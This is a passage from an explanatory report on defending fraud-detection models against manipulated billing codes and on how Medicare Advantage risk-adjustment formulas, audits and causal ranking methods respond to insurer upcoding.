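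AdvCat offers three search methods. FSGS combines each new change with every subset of the earlier ones. Stochastic greedy search (SGS) does the same for a random selection of fields in each round. Upper-confidence bound search (UCBS) tries every field once and then relies on a bandit rule. The published formulas give the following numbers of queries for a record with 20 codes and ten substitutes for each.

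| Search | Three changes | Six changes |
|---|---|---|
| FSGS | 1,300 | 10,020 |
| SGS, five fields per round | 350 | 3,150 |
| UCBS | 203 | 206 |

An attack that uses the least computation to search for changes can make a model look more robust than it is. Orsini and colleagues attacked a fake news detector that was right about 61 percent of the time. SGS reduced its accuracy to 16 percent and FSGS to 20 percent, but UCBS, which needs the least computation, reduced it only to 33 percent. A time limit may again explain why FSGS did slightly worse than SGS.

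Orsini and colleagues' bound is loose, although they call the assessments provably accurate. It concerns the gap between the model's confidence in the correct label and in the nearest wrong one. Even with diminishing returns, if the best possible attack would close the gap completely, FSGS may leave a gap of up to 1/e (about 0.37), and SGS may leave one of up to 0.75. A model that passes may therefore still be breakable. The bound also assumes a smooth model, which excludes decision trees. AdvCat can find weaknesses, but it does not repair them or certify individual records.

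### Robust decision trees

An ordinary decision tree is trained to use the cutoffs that best separate its training records. If fraudulent amounts begin just above $500, the tree may split there, and a fraudster can then avoid detection by billing $499. Robust training assumes that any record an attacker could push across a cutoff might land on either side, which favors cutoffs in the gaps between groups of records.

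*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared eight methods on six datasets. The table shows the results for online payments. Accuracy under attack is the share of records that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s |
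| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s |
| Groot forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s |
| Robust forest | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 s |
| Robust boosted trees | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s |
| Robust Boost | 0.78 | 0.78 | 47 min |

Groot forests became much more robust without losing accuracy, and they took seconds to train. On the Adult dataset, however, ordinary forests were already about as robust as the specialised ones.

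Gerlach and colleagues allowed each payment field to change by only about 0.00015. On a field that ran from 0 to 1 and represented amounts up to $10,000, this would be $1.52. They chose this size so that an ordinary forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy, but the forest in the table lost almost all of it, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the forest's tuning. They also converted categories into numbers, and a change this small can't turn one category into another. They suspect that some of their boosted models looked robust only because those models mostly predicted the larger class.

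Their results under attack come from exact verification, which expresses the trees as a system of equations and yes-or-no variables and uses a solver to check whether any permitted change alters the decision. A negative result proves that no such change exists, which a failed search cannot do. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and the time grew steeply, perhaps exponentially, with the number and depth of the trees. Boosted trees were about ten times as fast to verify as forests.

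*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) applies the same method to two tree-based network intrusion detectors. In earlier tests that searched for evasive changes, both detectors still caught over 99 percent of the altered attacks at the largest budget. The exact method confirmed that the detectors were robust within the permitted changes and that weak searches didn't explain the result. This robustness doesn't extend to new kinds of attack, and other tree models have failed badly in tests with other data and budgets.

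### Randomised smoothing for codes

Randomised smoothing can certify any model, because it uses only the model's outputs. The payer makes thousands of noisy copies of a claim, runs the model on each, and flags the claim if the model flags a large enough share of the copies. The certificate is an upper limit on how much a change to the claim can alter that share.

The standard version adds random amounts to every number in the record. If the model flags a share p of the copies and the threshold is τ, the decision is safe within a straight-line distance of

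r = σ × [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ) ]

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With p = 0.99, τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, r is 0.58. Swapping one code for another is a distance of 1.41, so the certificate doesn't cover a single swap. Raising σ to 1 extends the radius to 2.33, enough for two swaps, but so much noise drowns out entries that are only ever 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues observed in 2022 that this method was hard to apply directly to categories.

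The certificates in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still do not cover an attacker who flips a yes-or-no field, because they extend to a distance of at most 0.15 and a flip is a distance of 1. The paper leaves a fully rigorous certificate for mixed data to future work.

For codes, the noise can hide entries instead of adding to them. Suppose it hides each field of a claim with 80 percent probability, and the model flags 99 percent of the copies. If the attacker changes one field, the noise hides the change in 80 percent of copies, which look just as they would have without the attack. The change can affect at most the other 20 percent, so the model still flags at least 79 percent. After k changes, the guaranteed share is

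0.99 − (1 − 0.8ᵏ)

This gives 63 percent after two changes, 50.2 percent after three and 40 percent after four. If the payer flags a claim when the model flags more than half the copies, the claim will still be flagged after any three changes. But each copy contains only a fifth of the claim on average. If the only sign of fraud is a false D40, four fifths of the copies don't contain it, so the model is unlikely to flag 99 percent of all the copies.

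Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, provide a single certificate that covers changes to categories and numbers together. Combining separate certificates for codes and amounts isn't enough for a payer, because an attacker who stays within both limits may change the decision by altering both at once. In a small test on the Adult data, they could certify more than 30 percent of records against numeric changes of up to 1.9 when the categories stayed fixed. They could certify no records against numeric changes beyond 0.75 when the attacker could also change two categories.

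They used 10,000 noisy copies per input. If a claims model takes a thousandth of a second per copy, each claim takes ten seconds, and 100,000 claims take more than 11 days on one computer. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed decision, not to the original model's answer on the unaltered claim. *Position* (2025) explains that the guarantee holds at a chosen level of confidence because sampling only estimates the share of flagged copies.

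### Monotone models: added codes cannot lower suspicion

Suppose the code D80 adds 3 to a claim's fraud score, each of several routine codes subtracts 1, and the threshold is 1. A provider can add three routine codes to bring the score down to 0. In a monotone model, adding a code never lowers the score, so a provider can't bring a flagged claim below the threshold by adding routine codes.

Monotonicity matters for the features as well as the model. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) proved that a detector resists a set of permitted changes if those changes never lower its features and raising a feature never lowers its score. Proportions can violate the first condition. For example, adding routine codes to a claim lowers the share of its codes that are complications. They also proved that any robust detector can be written as a monotone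 model on suitably transformed features. However, that proof starts from a detector that is already robust, so it doesn't show how to find those features.

Substitutions break the guarantee because they remove one code and add another. If two codes are interchangeable, the payer can merge them into one feature that counts occurrences of either code, so swapping them leaves that feature unchanged. Gimenez and colleagues' system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It is provably robust only if the examples include every kind of change the attacker can make.

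Earlier monotone detectors paid for their security. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite one that lost about 13 percent of its detection rate, because no feature could count as evidence of innocence. Their own model, MalSets, detects malicious Android apps from sets of features such as permissions, and works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the name of each feature into a list of numbers, and a small network transforms that list.
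2. For each position in the lists, MalSets keeps the largest value found among all the app's features. An added feature can raise this maximum but can't lower it.
3. A monotone network turns the maximums into a score.

The network in the first step doesn't have to be monotone, which gives the model more freedom to learn. Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 224,965 apps from four years. None of five families of attack evaded it, and it performed about as well as the best detectors when nobody attacked. Because it reads names, it can use features that didn't exist during training, which made up 85 percent of the distinct features in the test period. A claims model built this way might read the official descriptions of new codes each year, though the experiments covered only apps.

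The method suits malware better than billing. Malware authors mostly avoid deleting features because the program may stop working, and Herzog and colleagues leave deletions out of their threat model. A provider can freely delete secondary diagnoses that don't affect payment and has to keep only the codes that earn the money. If the payer tried to catch these deletions by making the model flag a claim that lists only the principal diagnosis and D80, a monotone model would also flag every other claim that contains those two codes, including honest ones.

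A monotone model may also hurt honest providers. A cancer diagnosis can explain an expensive scan, but in such a model it can't lower the claim's suspicion score. A hospital that lists every condition its patients have would tend to score higher than one that leaves some out, so the model could discourage complete coding.

### Choosing and combining defences

| Defence | Model type | Accuracy cost | Threat covered | Speed |
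|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking mutable fields | Any | 0.2 to 12.4 percentage points in three tests | Any change to those fields | Fast |
| Adversarial training | Mainly neural networks; trees with black-box attacks | From none to more than blanking | Attacks like those used in training, without proof | Slow to train |
| Additive certificate | Additive models | Loses combinations of codes | Any edits up to a proven number | Almost instant |
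| Robust trees | Forests and boosted trees | Little or none in most tests | Small numeric changes; proof requires a solver | Usually fast to train, slow to verify |
| Randomised smoothing | Any | Often large for codes | A few changed fields, with high confidence | Thousands of runs per claim |
| Monotone model | Neural networks and trees | About 13% of detections in one older model, little in MalSets | Any number of additions | About as fast as an ordinary model |

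A payer can combine some of these defences. In the additive example, suppose the drops of 0.9 and 0.4 come from adding codes and those of 0.6 and 0.3 from deleting them. If the payer makes the model monotone, additions can no longer lower the score, and the two deletions together lower it by only 0.9. If the margin stays at 2.0, the claim withstands all four edits instead of three. But the payer has to recalculate the margin, because retraining the model to be monotone may bring the claim closer to the threshold.

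## Designing payment formulas that are harder to exploit

A claims model can resist every altered code without changing the payment formula. To pay less for false diagnoses, the payer has to change the formula's rules. The payer tries to publish a rule that will still work after organisations alter their inputs to gain from it, a problem researchers call strategic classification. Each organisation keeps altering inputs until the next change would cost more than it brings in.

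### How far an insurer will go

Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, apply this idea to Medicare Advantage, where private insurers report their members' diagnoses. They assume a linear formula,

payment = θ·x + b

where x lists a member's reported diagnoses, θ holds the payment weight of each diagnosis, and b is a fixed amount that applies to everyone. If an insurer changes the reported diagnoses by a, it gains θ·a and pays a cost of ½aᵀHa. It therefore maximises

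θ·a − ½aᵀHa

A little more reporting brings in θ and costs Ha. The insurer stops when the two are equal, which gives its best response:

a* = H⁻¹θ

The diagonal entries of the cost matrix H show how quickly the cost of inflating each diagnosis rises, and the other entries show how work on one diagnosis affects the cost of another. The inverse, H⁻¹, measures how easy manipulation is. If a chart review for one diagnosis often turns up a second, H⁻¹ links the two, and raising the weight of the first increases reporting of both.

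Suppose a single diagnosis pays $2,000 a year and H is $20,000. The insurer's best response is to add 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.1 diagnoses per member, or ten per hundred members. This brings in $200 per member and costs $100. If the payer halves the weight to $1,000, the insurer adds only five diagnoses per hundred members, each worth half as much, so the extra payment falls to $50 per member. In general, the extra payment is θᵀH⁻¹θ, which depends on the square of the weights.

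Real diagnosis codes are binary, but the formula can still describe an average. If the cost of adding the code is spread evenly across members from near zero to $20,000, the insurer adds it wherever the cost is below $2,000. That is a tenth of members, at an average cost of $1,000 each, which gives the same totals as before. The approximation fails if costs cluster around a few values or if many members already have the code. It also suits risk adjustment better than tiered hospital payment.

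### Four ways to change the formula

Kaur and colleagues judge a formula by how well it predicts the cost of care after insurers have responded. The average squared error is

(θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + (b + θᵀH⁻¹θ)² + σ²

Here θ* is the set of weights that best predicts cost from honest records, and Σ describes how the diagnoses vary and occur together. The first term is the loss from using any other weights. The second is the inflation left after the fixed amount b, which can be negative, offsets some of it. The last term, σ², is variation in cost that no weights could predict.

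| Change to the formula | Effect on manipulation | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a diagnosis | Reporting it no longer pays | Payment is too low for patients who have it, unless other entries predict their costs |
| Shrink its weight | Halving the weight removes three quarters of the inflation | The same underpayment, but smaller |
| Give related diagnoses equal weight | Exaggerating severity no longer pays | Payment is too low for severe cases and too high for mild ones |
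| Subtract the expected inflation | Each code pays as much as before | Correct on average if the payer predicts the inflation correctly |

A payer that knew H exactly would need only the last of these, because keeping the accurate weights and setting b to −θ*ᵀH⁻¹θ* makes the first two terms zero. But payers don't know H, and insurers differ.

### Accurate codes can also bring overpayment

Medicare estimates its payment weights from the claims of people in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly. According to MedPAC's (2026) comment letter on the proposed rules for 2027, these records are incomplete because Medicare tends to pay for doctors' visits and outpatient care by procedure, which gives providers little incentive to record diagnoses beyond the main reason for a visit. When a condition goes unrecorded, the calculation attributes its cost to other variables.

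Suppose that 20 of every 100 people have a condition that adds $4,000 a year to their costs, but traditional Medicare's records list it for only 10. The average cost of everyone without the code includes the 10 unrecorded patients, so it is $444 too high. The weight for the code becomes $4,000 − $444 = $3,556. If a private insurer with the same mix of patients records all 20 cases, it receives $444 for each of its 100 members and $3,556 for each of the 20 diagnoses. That totals about $115,600, while the condition costs only $80,000 to treat.

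Every code in this example is true, so removing false diagnoses would not correct the overpayment. The overpayment comes from applying weights estimated on sparse records to fuller ones. Changing the formula can reduce it without anyone having to establish who upcoded.

### What Medicare changed in 2024

Medicare's risk formula groups diagnosis codes into condition categories and gives weights to some of those categories. In 2024 Medicare began to phase in a new version of the formula. CMS designs the categories according to ten principles, and the tenth is that payment models should leave out discretionary diagnoses. To apply this principle, CMS looked for conditions that private insurers reported much more often than traditional Medicare did, then asked clinicians whether doctors could reasonably differ about when to record them.

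CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2024 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2023) explains why three categories lost their payment weight:

- Protein-calorie malnutrition. Insurers reported severe cases less often than traditional Medicare did, but mild and unspecified cases much more often. CMS explored separate categories for severe and milder malnutrition, but stopped paying for the condition altogether because coding was variable.
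- Angina pectoris. A patient with nothing more than chest pain may receive this diagnosis. CMS kept unstable angina, which has specific diagnostic criteria.
- Narrowed leg arteries with pain on walking. Some patients don't know they have the condition until someone screens them for it.

CMS also gave equal weight to three categories of diabetes. Under the old formula, insurers reported diabetes with chronic complications far more often than traditional Medicare did, and uncomplicated diabetes less often. A single laboratory finding could move a patient into the more severe category, even if it made no difference to treatment. With equal weights, that move no longer raises the payment, though a complication such as kidney disease can still raise it through its own category.

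CMS also gave three categories of heart failure equal weights, while more severe heart failure kept its own weight. Two stages of kidney disease share a weight for a different reason, as their codes were too new for CMS to estimate separate costs.

Equal weights for mild and severe forms of a disease increase the reward for falsely diagnosing the mild form. Suppose that 80 patients have a mild form that costs an extra $1,200 a year and 20 have a severe form that costs an extra $3,600. A single weight of $1,680 covers the total and removes the $2,400 gain from relabelling a mild case as severe. But it raises the gain from giving a healthy person the mild diagnosis from $1,200 to $1,680. Equal weights therefore suit diseases whose presence is easy to verify but whose severity is open to judgement.

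The new formula pays for 7,770 diagnosis codes, down from 9,797, while the number of paying categories rose from 86 to 115. The drop in codes is a poor measure of resistance to manipulation. Of the 2,236 codes that lost payment, CMS says it removed only 75 because of the tenth principle and the rest in a general clinical revision.

MedPAC's estimates suggest that the revision as a whole had a large effect. In 2024, Medicare paid insurers using a blend of the old and new formulas, and MedPAC found that coding intensity was 8.8 percentage points lower under the new one. The gap mostly reflects how the two formulas treat the same reporting, since insurers had barely had time to adapt to the new weights.

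### Subtracting a flat percentage

Since 2010, Medicare has also reduced all private insurers' risk scores by a uniform percentage. The reduction was 3.41 percent through 2013. Congress then set a minimum of about 4.9 percent for 2014, which rose to 5.9 percent by 2018. According to MedPAC, this minimum will apply until CMS adopts a formula based on private insurers' own diagnoses, costs and use of care.

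Suppose one insurer codes exactly as traditional Medicare does, while another inflates its scores by 15 percent. After the 5.9 percent reduction, the first receives 94.1 percent of the correct payment and the second receives 1.15 × 0.941, or 108.2 percent. The honest insurer is underpaid, and the other keeps more than half of its excess payment. The incentive to add diagnoses barely changes, because an extra diagnosis still earns 94.1 percent of its original value.

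As of February 2024, CMS had also not documented the analysis behind its choice of a 5.9 percent reduction, according to *Medicare Advantage*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO thought that the reduction, together with the removal of codes that insurers reported differently, had probably made the adjustment more accurate. Fiedler (2026), of the Brookings Institution, cites a preliminary MedPAC estimate that coding would inflate payments by 4 percent in 2026 even after the reduction.

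### The rules for 2026 and 2027

Medicare calculated a third of each risk score with the new formula in 2024, two thirds in 2025, and the whole score in 2026 (CMS, *2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement*, 2025).

For 2027, CMS proposed to keep the same categories but re-estimate their weights using 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending. It dropped this plan in April 2026 to give insurers more time to adjust. *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (Rajan, 2026), a July memo to insurers, confirmed that the 2024 formula would continue. The weights for 2027 therefore still come from 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending.

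MedPAC supported the newer data but warned that spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, distorted the proposed weights. Traditional Medicare's spending on these products had risen from about $1 billion in 2021 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and new payment rules were about to reduce it sharply. Using the 2024 peak lowered the weights of many unrelated conditions. MedPAC suggested adjusting the spending data to the new prices before estimating the weights. The episode also qualifies Kaur and colleagues' assumption that the payer can estimate its weights from unmanipulated data. Traditional Medicare gives providers little reason to inflate most diagnoses, but its spending can still predict future costs poorly.

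CMS kept the 5.9 percent reduction for 2027, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. The main change is that CMS will exclude diagnoses from chart reviews that aren't linked to a visit. CMS estimates in its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) that this will lower payments by 1.53 percent on average. Without the exception for people who switch insurers, the decrease would have been 1.78 percent. CMS will also exclude diagnoses from audio-only appointments, which it expects to have no effect on average payments.

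In the model, excluding a source of diagnoses leaves θ unchanged and raises H. The insurer receives the same payment for a condition as before but has to find it in a visit. MedPAC supports the exclusion partly because government reviewers had found people with an unlinked chart review but no record of a visit at which a doctor could have made the diagnosis. Fiedler says only that the exclusion "might" reduce coding intensity. Insurers could replace some of the lost diagnoses by linking more reviews to visits or arranging new appointments. Even if they replace none, the saving is smaller than one year's growth in risk scores from coding. CMS expects the underlying coding trend to raise risk scores by 2.5 percent in 2027, up from the 2.1 percent it expected for 2026.

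### When the payer doesn't know the cost of manipulation

Kaur and colleagues use a small example to show why subtracting the expected inflation can go wrong. The example has one diagnosis, with a true weight of 1 and a variance of 1. The ease of manipulation, K = H⁻¹, lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and the payer's best guess is the midpoint, 1.5.

One option is to keep the weight at 1 and subtract 1.5. The inflation is K × 1², so the remaining error is (K − 1.5)², which is zero if K is 1.5, as guessed, and 1 at either end of the range.

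The other option is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that chooses weights to minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

A larger λ produces smaller weights. Here λ = 1 halves the weight to 0.5. The loss of accuracy is (0.5 − 1)² = 1/4. Inflation is now K × 0.5², which is at most 2.5 × 0.25 = 5/8, and its square is 25/64. The worst-case error is therefore 1/4 + 25/64 = 41/64, or about 0.64.

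The table adds two cases calculated in the same way: making no correction, and shrinking the weight while also subtracting the inflation expected at the smaller weight. All the errors exclude the unpredictable part, σ².

| Rule | Error if K is 1.5 | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, no subtraction | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| Weight 1, subtract 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight 0.5, no subtraction | 0.39 | 0.64 |
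| Weight 0.5, subtract 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Subtracting the payer's guess of the inflation works better when that guess is good, and shrinking the weight is safer when the guess may be far off. Using both gives the lowest worst-case error, because a smaller weight leaves less inflation to predict.

The same arithmetic applies if the range of K represents different insurers. Subtracting the same amount for every insurer then underpays one that finds manipulation difficult and overpays one that finds it easy, as the flat 5.9 percent reduction does. Shrinking the weight brings the two insurers' payments closer together.

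Dropping a diagnosis works best when another entry can replace it. In a second example, Kaur and colleagues add a diagnosis that is much harder to inflate and has a correlation of 0.98 with the first. Ridge regression on both diagnoses has a worst-case error of about 0.24. Using only the new diagnosis gives a worst-case error of 0.27 without shrinkage and 0.17 with shrinkage.

### Which diagnoses to keep

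These examples suggest that a payer shouldn't drop diagnoses simply because they are easy to inflate. Ridge regression applies the same penalty to every weight. If all the conditions in a formula are about equally easy to inflate, the payer can keep them and use one penalty to shrink their weights. If one condition is ten times as easy to inflate as the rest, a penalty strong enough for that condition shrinks the other weights too much, and dropping the condition may be better. The decision also depends on how much the condition improves the prediction and whether other conditions carry the same information.

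Kaur and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation of Medicare's formula, using 5,000 artificial beneficiaries from the upcoding simulator described earlier. Of the 115 condition categories that Medicare pays for, 30 occurred in these data, and the average person had 1.5 of them. The researchers treated Medicare's published weights as the true costs and added random variation. To estimate how easy each condition was to inflate, they used research by Kronick and colleagues, who had found that ten groups of diagnoses accounted for almost all of the difference in measured risk between private insurers and traditional Medicare in 2021.

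Thirty conditions form more than a billion possible subsets. For each level of shrinkage, the program first lets conditions be partly included, which makes the problem easier to solve, and keeps those with the largest shares. It then adds, drops or swaps one condition at a time as long as each change reduces the error. In 30 smaller tests where the researchers could check every subset, this method always found the best subset.

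Keeping 25 conditions and shrinking their weights reduced the error after manipulation by about 40 percent, compared with ridge regression on all 30. It also did better than:

- dropping all the most intensely coded groups and shrinking the rest
- keeping the 25 conditions most closely related to cost
- keeping the 25 conditions that were hardest to inflate
- using the same 25 conditions without shrinkage

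The 25 conditions included all six intensely coded groups that occurred in the data. Keeping 20 conditions, including only some of those groups, produced the lowest error, but the difference was tiny.

This result depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. They reduced the intensely coded groups' scores for ease of manipulation, keeping only a quarter of the amount by which each exceeded the ordinary level. This lowered the highest possible score from 34 times the ordinary level to about nine times. They explain that with the original scores, the calculation would have favoured dropping these groups almost automatically. The simulation therefore shows that keeping such conditions can be right under plausible costs, but not whether Medicare should keep them.

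The 40 percent figure also depends on how predictable medical costs are. Only a fifth of the variation in the simulated costs was random, whereas Medicare's formula leaves 86.4 percent of the variation in spending unexplained among people aged 65 and over who are not also on Medicaid. With that much unpredictable variation, the same improvement would reduce the total error by at most about 7 percent. The smaller reduction matters less to the payer's budget, because random errors largely cancel out across thousands of members and errors from inflated codes don't.

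Kaur and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They treat codes as continuous quantities, give every insurer the same costs and study a single response to a single formula. Their main comparison also leaves out the flat subtraction that Medicare uses alongside its other changes.

### The price for patients who are truly ill

A smaller weight reduces payment for honest diagnoses as well as false ones. If a condition adds $2,000 to a patient's costs and the formula pays $1,000, the insurer is underpaid by $1,000 for every genuine case.

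Dropping the condition from the formula takes this further. Suppose ten members in a hundred have an illness that adds $5,000 a year to their costs, and nothing else in their records predicts it. Without a weight for the illness, the formula spreads the $50,000 across all hundred members, at $500 each. The total is still right, but the insurer loses $4,500 on each sick member and gains $500 on each of the others. An insurer that attracts only two such patients per hundred members receives $50,000 for care that costs $10,000. Insurers no longer gain from reporting the illness, but they do gain from avoiding people who have it, an incentive that risk adjustment exists largely to remove.

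Insurers and doctors raised this concern about the 2024 formula. One pointed out that patients with angina cost more than twice as much as a typical person on Medicare. Others feared that the formula would underpay for frail people in institutions and patients with HIV once malnutrition no longer counted, or that diabetes would be diagnosed later. Because an unspecified complication of diabetes now pays as much as a severe one, some objected that equal weights contradict another of CMS's principles, that the formula should encourage specific coding.

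CMS replied that a category's weight can't be judged alone. When it removes a category, the weights of other conditions and of age and sex rise, so that the formula still predicts total spending. CMS expects the cost of malnutrition, for example, to move to underlying illnesses such as cancer. This partly answers the objection about angina, since a patient with high total costs may have other recorded conditions that bring in enough money. The reweighting doesn't help a patient whose only recorded condition is the one CMS removed.

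The published accuracy figures don't settle the dispute over removing the three discretionary categories. For people aged 65 and over without Medicaid, the share of variation the formula explains rose from 12.6 to 13.6 percent. But CMS calculated the old figure from 2014 and 2015 data and the new one from 2018 and 2019 data, and it changed many categories at once. The removal could have made the formula slightly less accurate while the other changes improved it. MedPAC (2024) called removing or constraining such categories a reasonable strategy and encouraged CMS to look for more, but asked it to consider the effect on people with those conditions. A direct test would compare payments with costs for those people alone, under versions of the formula that differ only in the disputed categories.

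A payer can also leave the weight alone and make inflation more expensive. Kaur and colleagues suggest targeted audits, verification or stricter reporting requirements for conditions that a payer must keep for legal or institutional reasons. In the $2,000 diagnosis example, doubling H to $40,000 halves the extra payment from $200 to $100 per member, and the insurer still receives the full $2,000 for each patient who has the condition.

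## Finding manipulated claims and checking them against records

Audits make false diagnoses more expensive only if auditors can find them. A false D40 code can satisfy every billing rule and look the same as thousands of legitimate entries, so auditors need evidence from outside the claim, such as the patient's treatment, other providers' claims, the medical record or the patient's later health. Consulting these sources costs more than checking the claim itself, so a payer can run cheap checks on every claim and save the expensive ones for a few.

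Suppose a payer receives 1,000 claims for stays with the hypothetical infection D10, 100 from each of ten hospitals. The major complication D40 appears on 100 of the claims. Of the patients on those 100 claims, 60 had the complication and 40 did not.

### Formal edits, then treatment

Formal edits come first because software can apply them to every claim almost instantly. All 40 false claims could pass these edits, which also stop some honest claims, such as one with a mistyped code or a rare but genuine pair of conditions. When a provider gets a claim back, it learns which rule the claim broke and can fix the form of a false claim without making it true.

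The payer can then compare the diagnosis with the treatment. Suppose doctors give the invented treatment P20 to 80 percent of patients who have D40 and, for other reasons, to 10 percent of similar patients who don't have D40.

| | Had D40 | Did not have D40 |
|---|---|---|
| P20 on the claim | 48 | 4 |
| No P20 on the claim | 12 | 36 |

Flagging the claims without P20 picks out 48 of the 100, and three quarters of those are false. The other 12 are honest claims for patients who needed only observation or a different treatment. Hospitals raised the same objection when insurers compared anaemia diagnoses with transfusions. The check also works only if claims record the treatment. Medicare pays one rate for a hospital stay, so a drug given on the ward may not appear on the claim. A provider that knows about the check can add P20 to the claim or, worse, give it to patients who don't need it.

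### Estimating how many diagnoses are false

The same idea can work on a whole insurer's records. A real illness affects what happens to the patient later, while a false code changes only the record. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, use this difference to estimate the share of an insurer's reported diagnoses that are false:

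share false = (τ′ − τ) / δ′

Here τ′ is the increase in deaths that the condition should cause among members reported to have it, estimated from records that nobody had a reason to inflate, and τ is the increase in the insurer's own data. The term δ′ is the increase the condition would cause among members not reported to have it. The method uses this group because it assumes that falsely coded members resemble the people in it. If the condition should raise the death rate by 20 percentage points in both groups, but members with the code die only 15 points more often than similar members without it, then (20 − 15) / 20, or a quarter, of the diagnoses are false.

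The researchers tried this on people who had just moved from traditional Medicare to a private insurer. They used traditional Medicare's records as the uninflated ones and matched similar people by their diagnoses from the year before the move. As controls, they included two conditions that don't affect payment, so insurers have no reason to invent them. The estimated share of false diagnoses was statistically indistinguishable from zero for both controls and clearly above zero for two conditions that did affect payment. The researchers also compared five insurers on one of the paid conditions, and two had estimated rates of false diagnoses clearly above zero.

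One of the paid conditions was protein-calorie malnutrition, which Medicare later dropped from its formula. Its removal fits the suspicion of upcoding, but the condition also exposes a weakness in the method. The extra cases that private insurers reported were mild or unspecified. Mild malnutrition is presumably less deadly than severe malnutrition, so recording more real but mild cases would shrink the gap in deaths just as false codes do. The method rules this out by assuming that a condition has the same effect on similar people in both sets of records. It also assumes that the data include everything that influences both the diagnosis and the risk of death. Zapzalka and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this second assumption statistically.

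The method suits only some diagnoses. The researchers included only conditions that raised the death rate by more than 10 percentage points, because weaker effects give unstable estimates. For a milder illness, a payer would need another outcome that the illness strongly affects. The method also produces a rate for a whole insurer, so auditors still have to find the individual false claims.

### Common manipulation is not an outlier

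The payer can also compare hospitals. Suppose one hospital lists D40 on 30 of its 100 claims while the other nine average fewer than eight. The difference justifies a closer look, but the hospital might be a regional centre that receives the sickest patients. If the 40 false codes were spread evenly across the ten hospitals, each hospital would list D40 about ten times and none would stand out.

Anomaly detection software has the same trouble with single claims. A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a record lies from the records most like it and treats isolated records as suspicious. A false D40 on a claim for a common infection has dozens of close neighbours, including the other false claims, so the detector does not flag it, while an isolated claim may be honest. A detector trained on known cases would not rely on rarity, but *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events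 in Medicare Health Plan Payment* notes that no labelled upcoding data exist, even for testing ways to measure upcoding.

### Ranking organisations by willingness to game

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, drop the search for strange claims and ask which organisations would inflate most if they all had the same patients. In their model, each organisation chooses the share of patients d for whom it reports a diagnosis, to maximise

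R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

The true share is d*, R is the payment and c is the cost of departing from the truth. λ measures an organisation's reluctance to game, so the payer wants to find the organisations with the lowest λ. In the paper's example, the payment equals the reported share d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so an organisation reports 1/(2λ) more than its true share.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
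|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to game (λ) | 10 | 30 |
| True share with the diagnosis | 5% | 12% |
| Share added | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Share reported | 10% | 13.7% |

Insurer 2 reports more diagnoses because its members are sicker, but insurer 1 has added three times as many false ones. An auditor who started with the insurer with the higher reported share would pick the wrong one.

Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can calculate λ from the reported share without knowing the true share, but insurers can still be ranked. If insurer 2 had insurer 1's members, it would report 5 + 1.7 = 6.7 percent, compared with the 10 percent that insurer 1 reports, so insurer 1 must be more willing to game. No one observes that swap, so the method estimates its result with causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under different circumstances. A model estimates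 how often each organisation reports the diagnosis for patients of a given age, sex and medical history, then predicts what each would report for the others' patients.

The researchers tested this on artificial data with 20 organisations and 500 patients each, and counted how many of the five worst offenders an auditor would find by working down each ranking. After seven audits, the auditor would find 86 percent of them on average using the best causal method, 52 percent using a nearest-neighbour detector, and 35 percent by choosing organisations at random.

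These figures come from a setting with strong confounding, in which the organisations most willing to game had the healthiest patients. Their true rates were low, so their reported rates did not look high even when inflated. At the strongest confounding tested, auditing the organisations with the highest reported rates worked worse than choosing organisations at random.

Without confounding, the causal method lost its advantage. Averaged over every possible number of audits, it found 61 percent of the worst offenders and the nearest-neighbour detector found 65 percent, a small difference given how much results varied between datasets. When every organisation has similar patients, a high reported rate is already a sign of gaming, and there are no differences in patient mix to adjust for. The detector did well because its score happened to follow the reported rate. When most patients lack a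 diagnosis, reporting it more often makes an organisation's records more varied. Chang and colleagues suspect that the causal method's weights, which are meant to balance the groups of patients, were also harder to estimate in this setting. Another causal method, DragonNet, found 76 percent in the same setting, so not every causal method lost its advantage.

The researchers chose the values of λ so that ranking by reported rate would work without confounding and fail when confounding was strong. The experiment shows that the method can correct this problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The published details also contain an error somewhere. Taken literally, the formula and values of λ would make every organisation report the diagnosis for every patient, but the paper describes the reported rates as low, so anyone repeating the test should start from the team's code.

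### The Medicare case study

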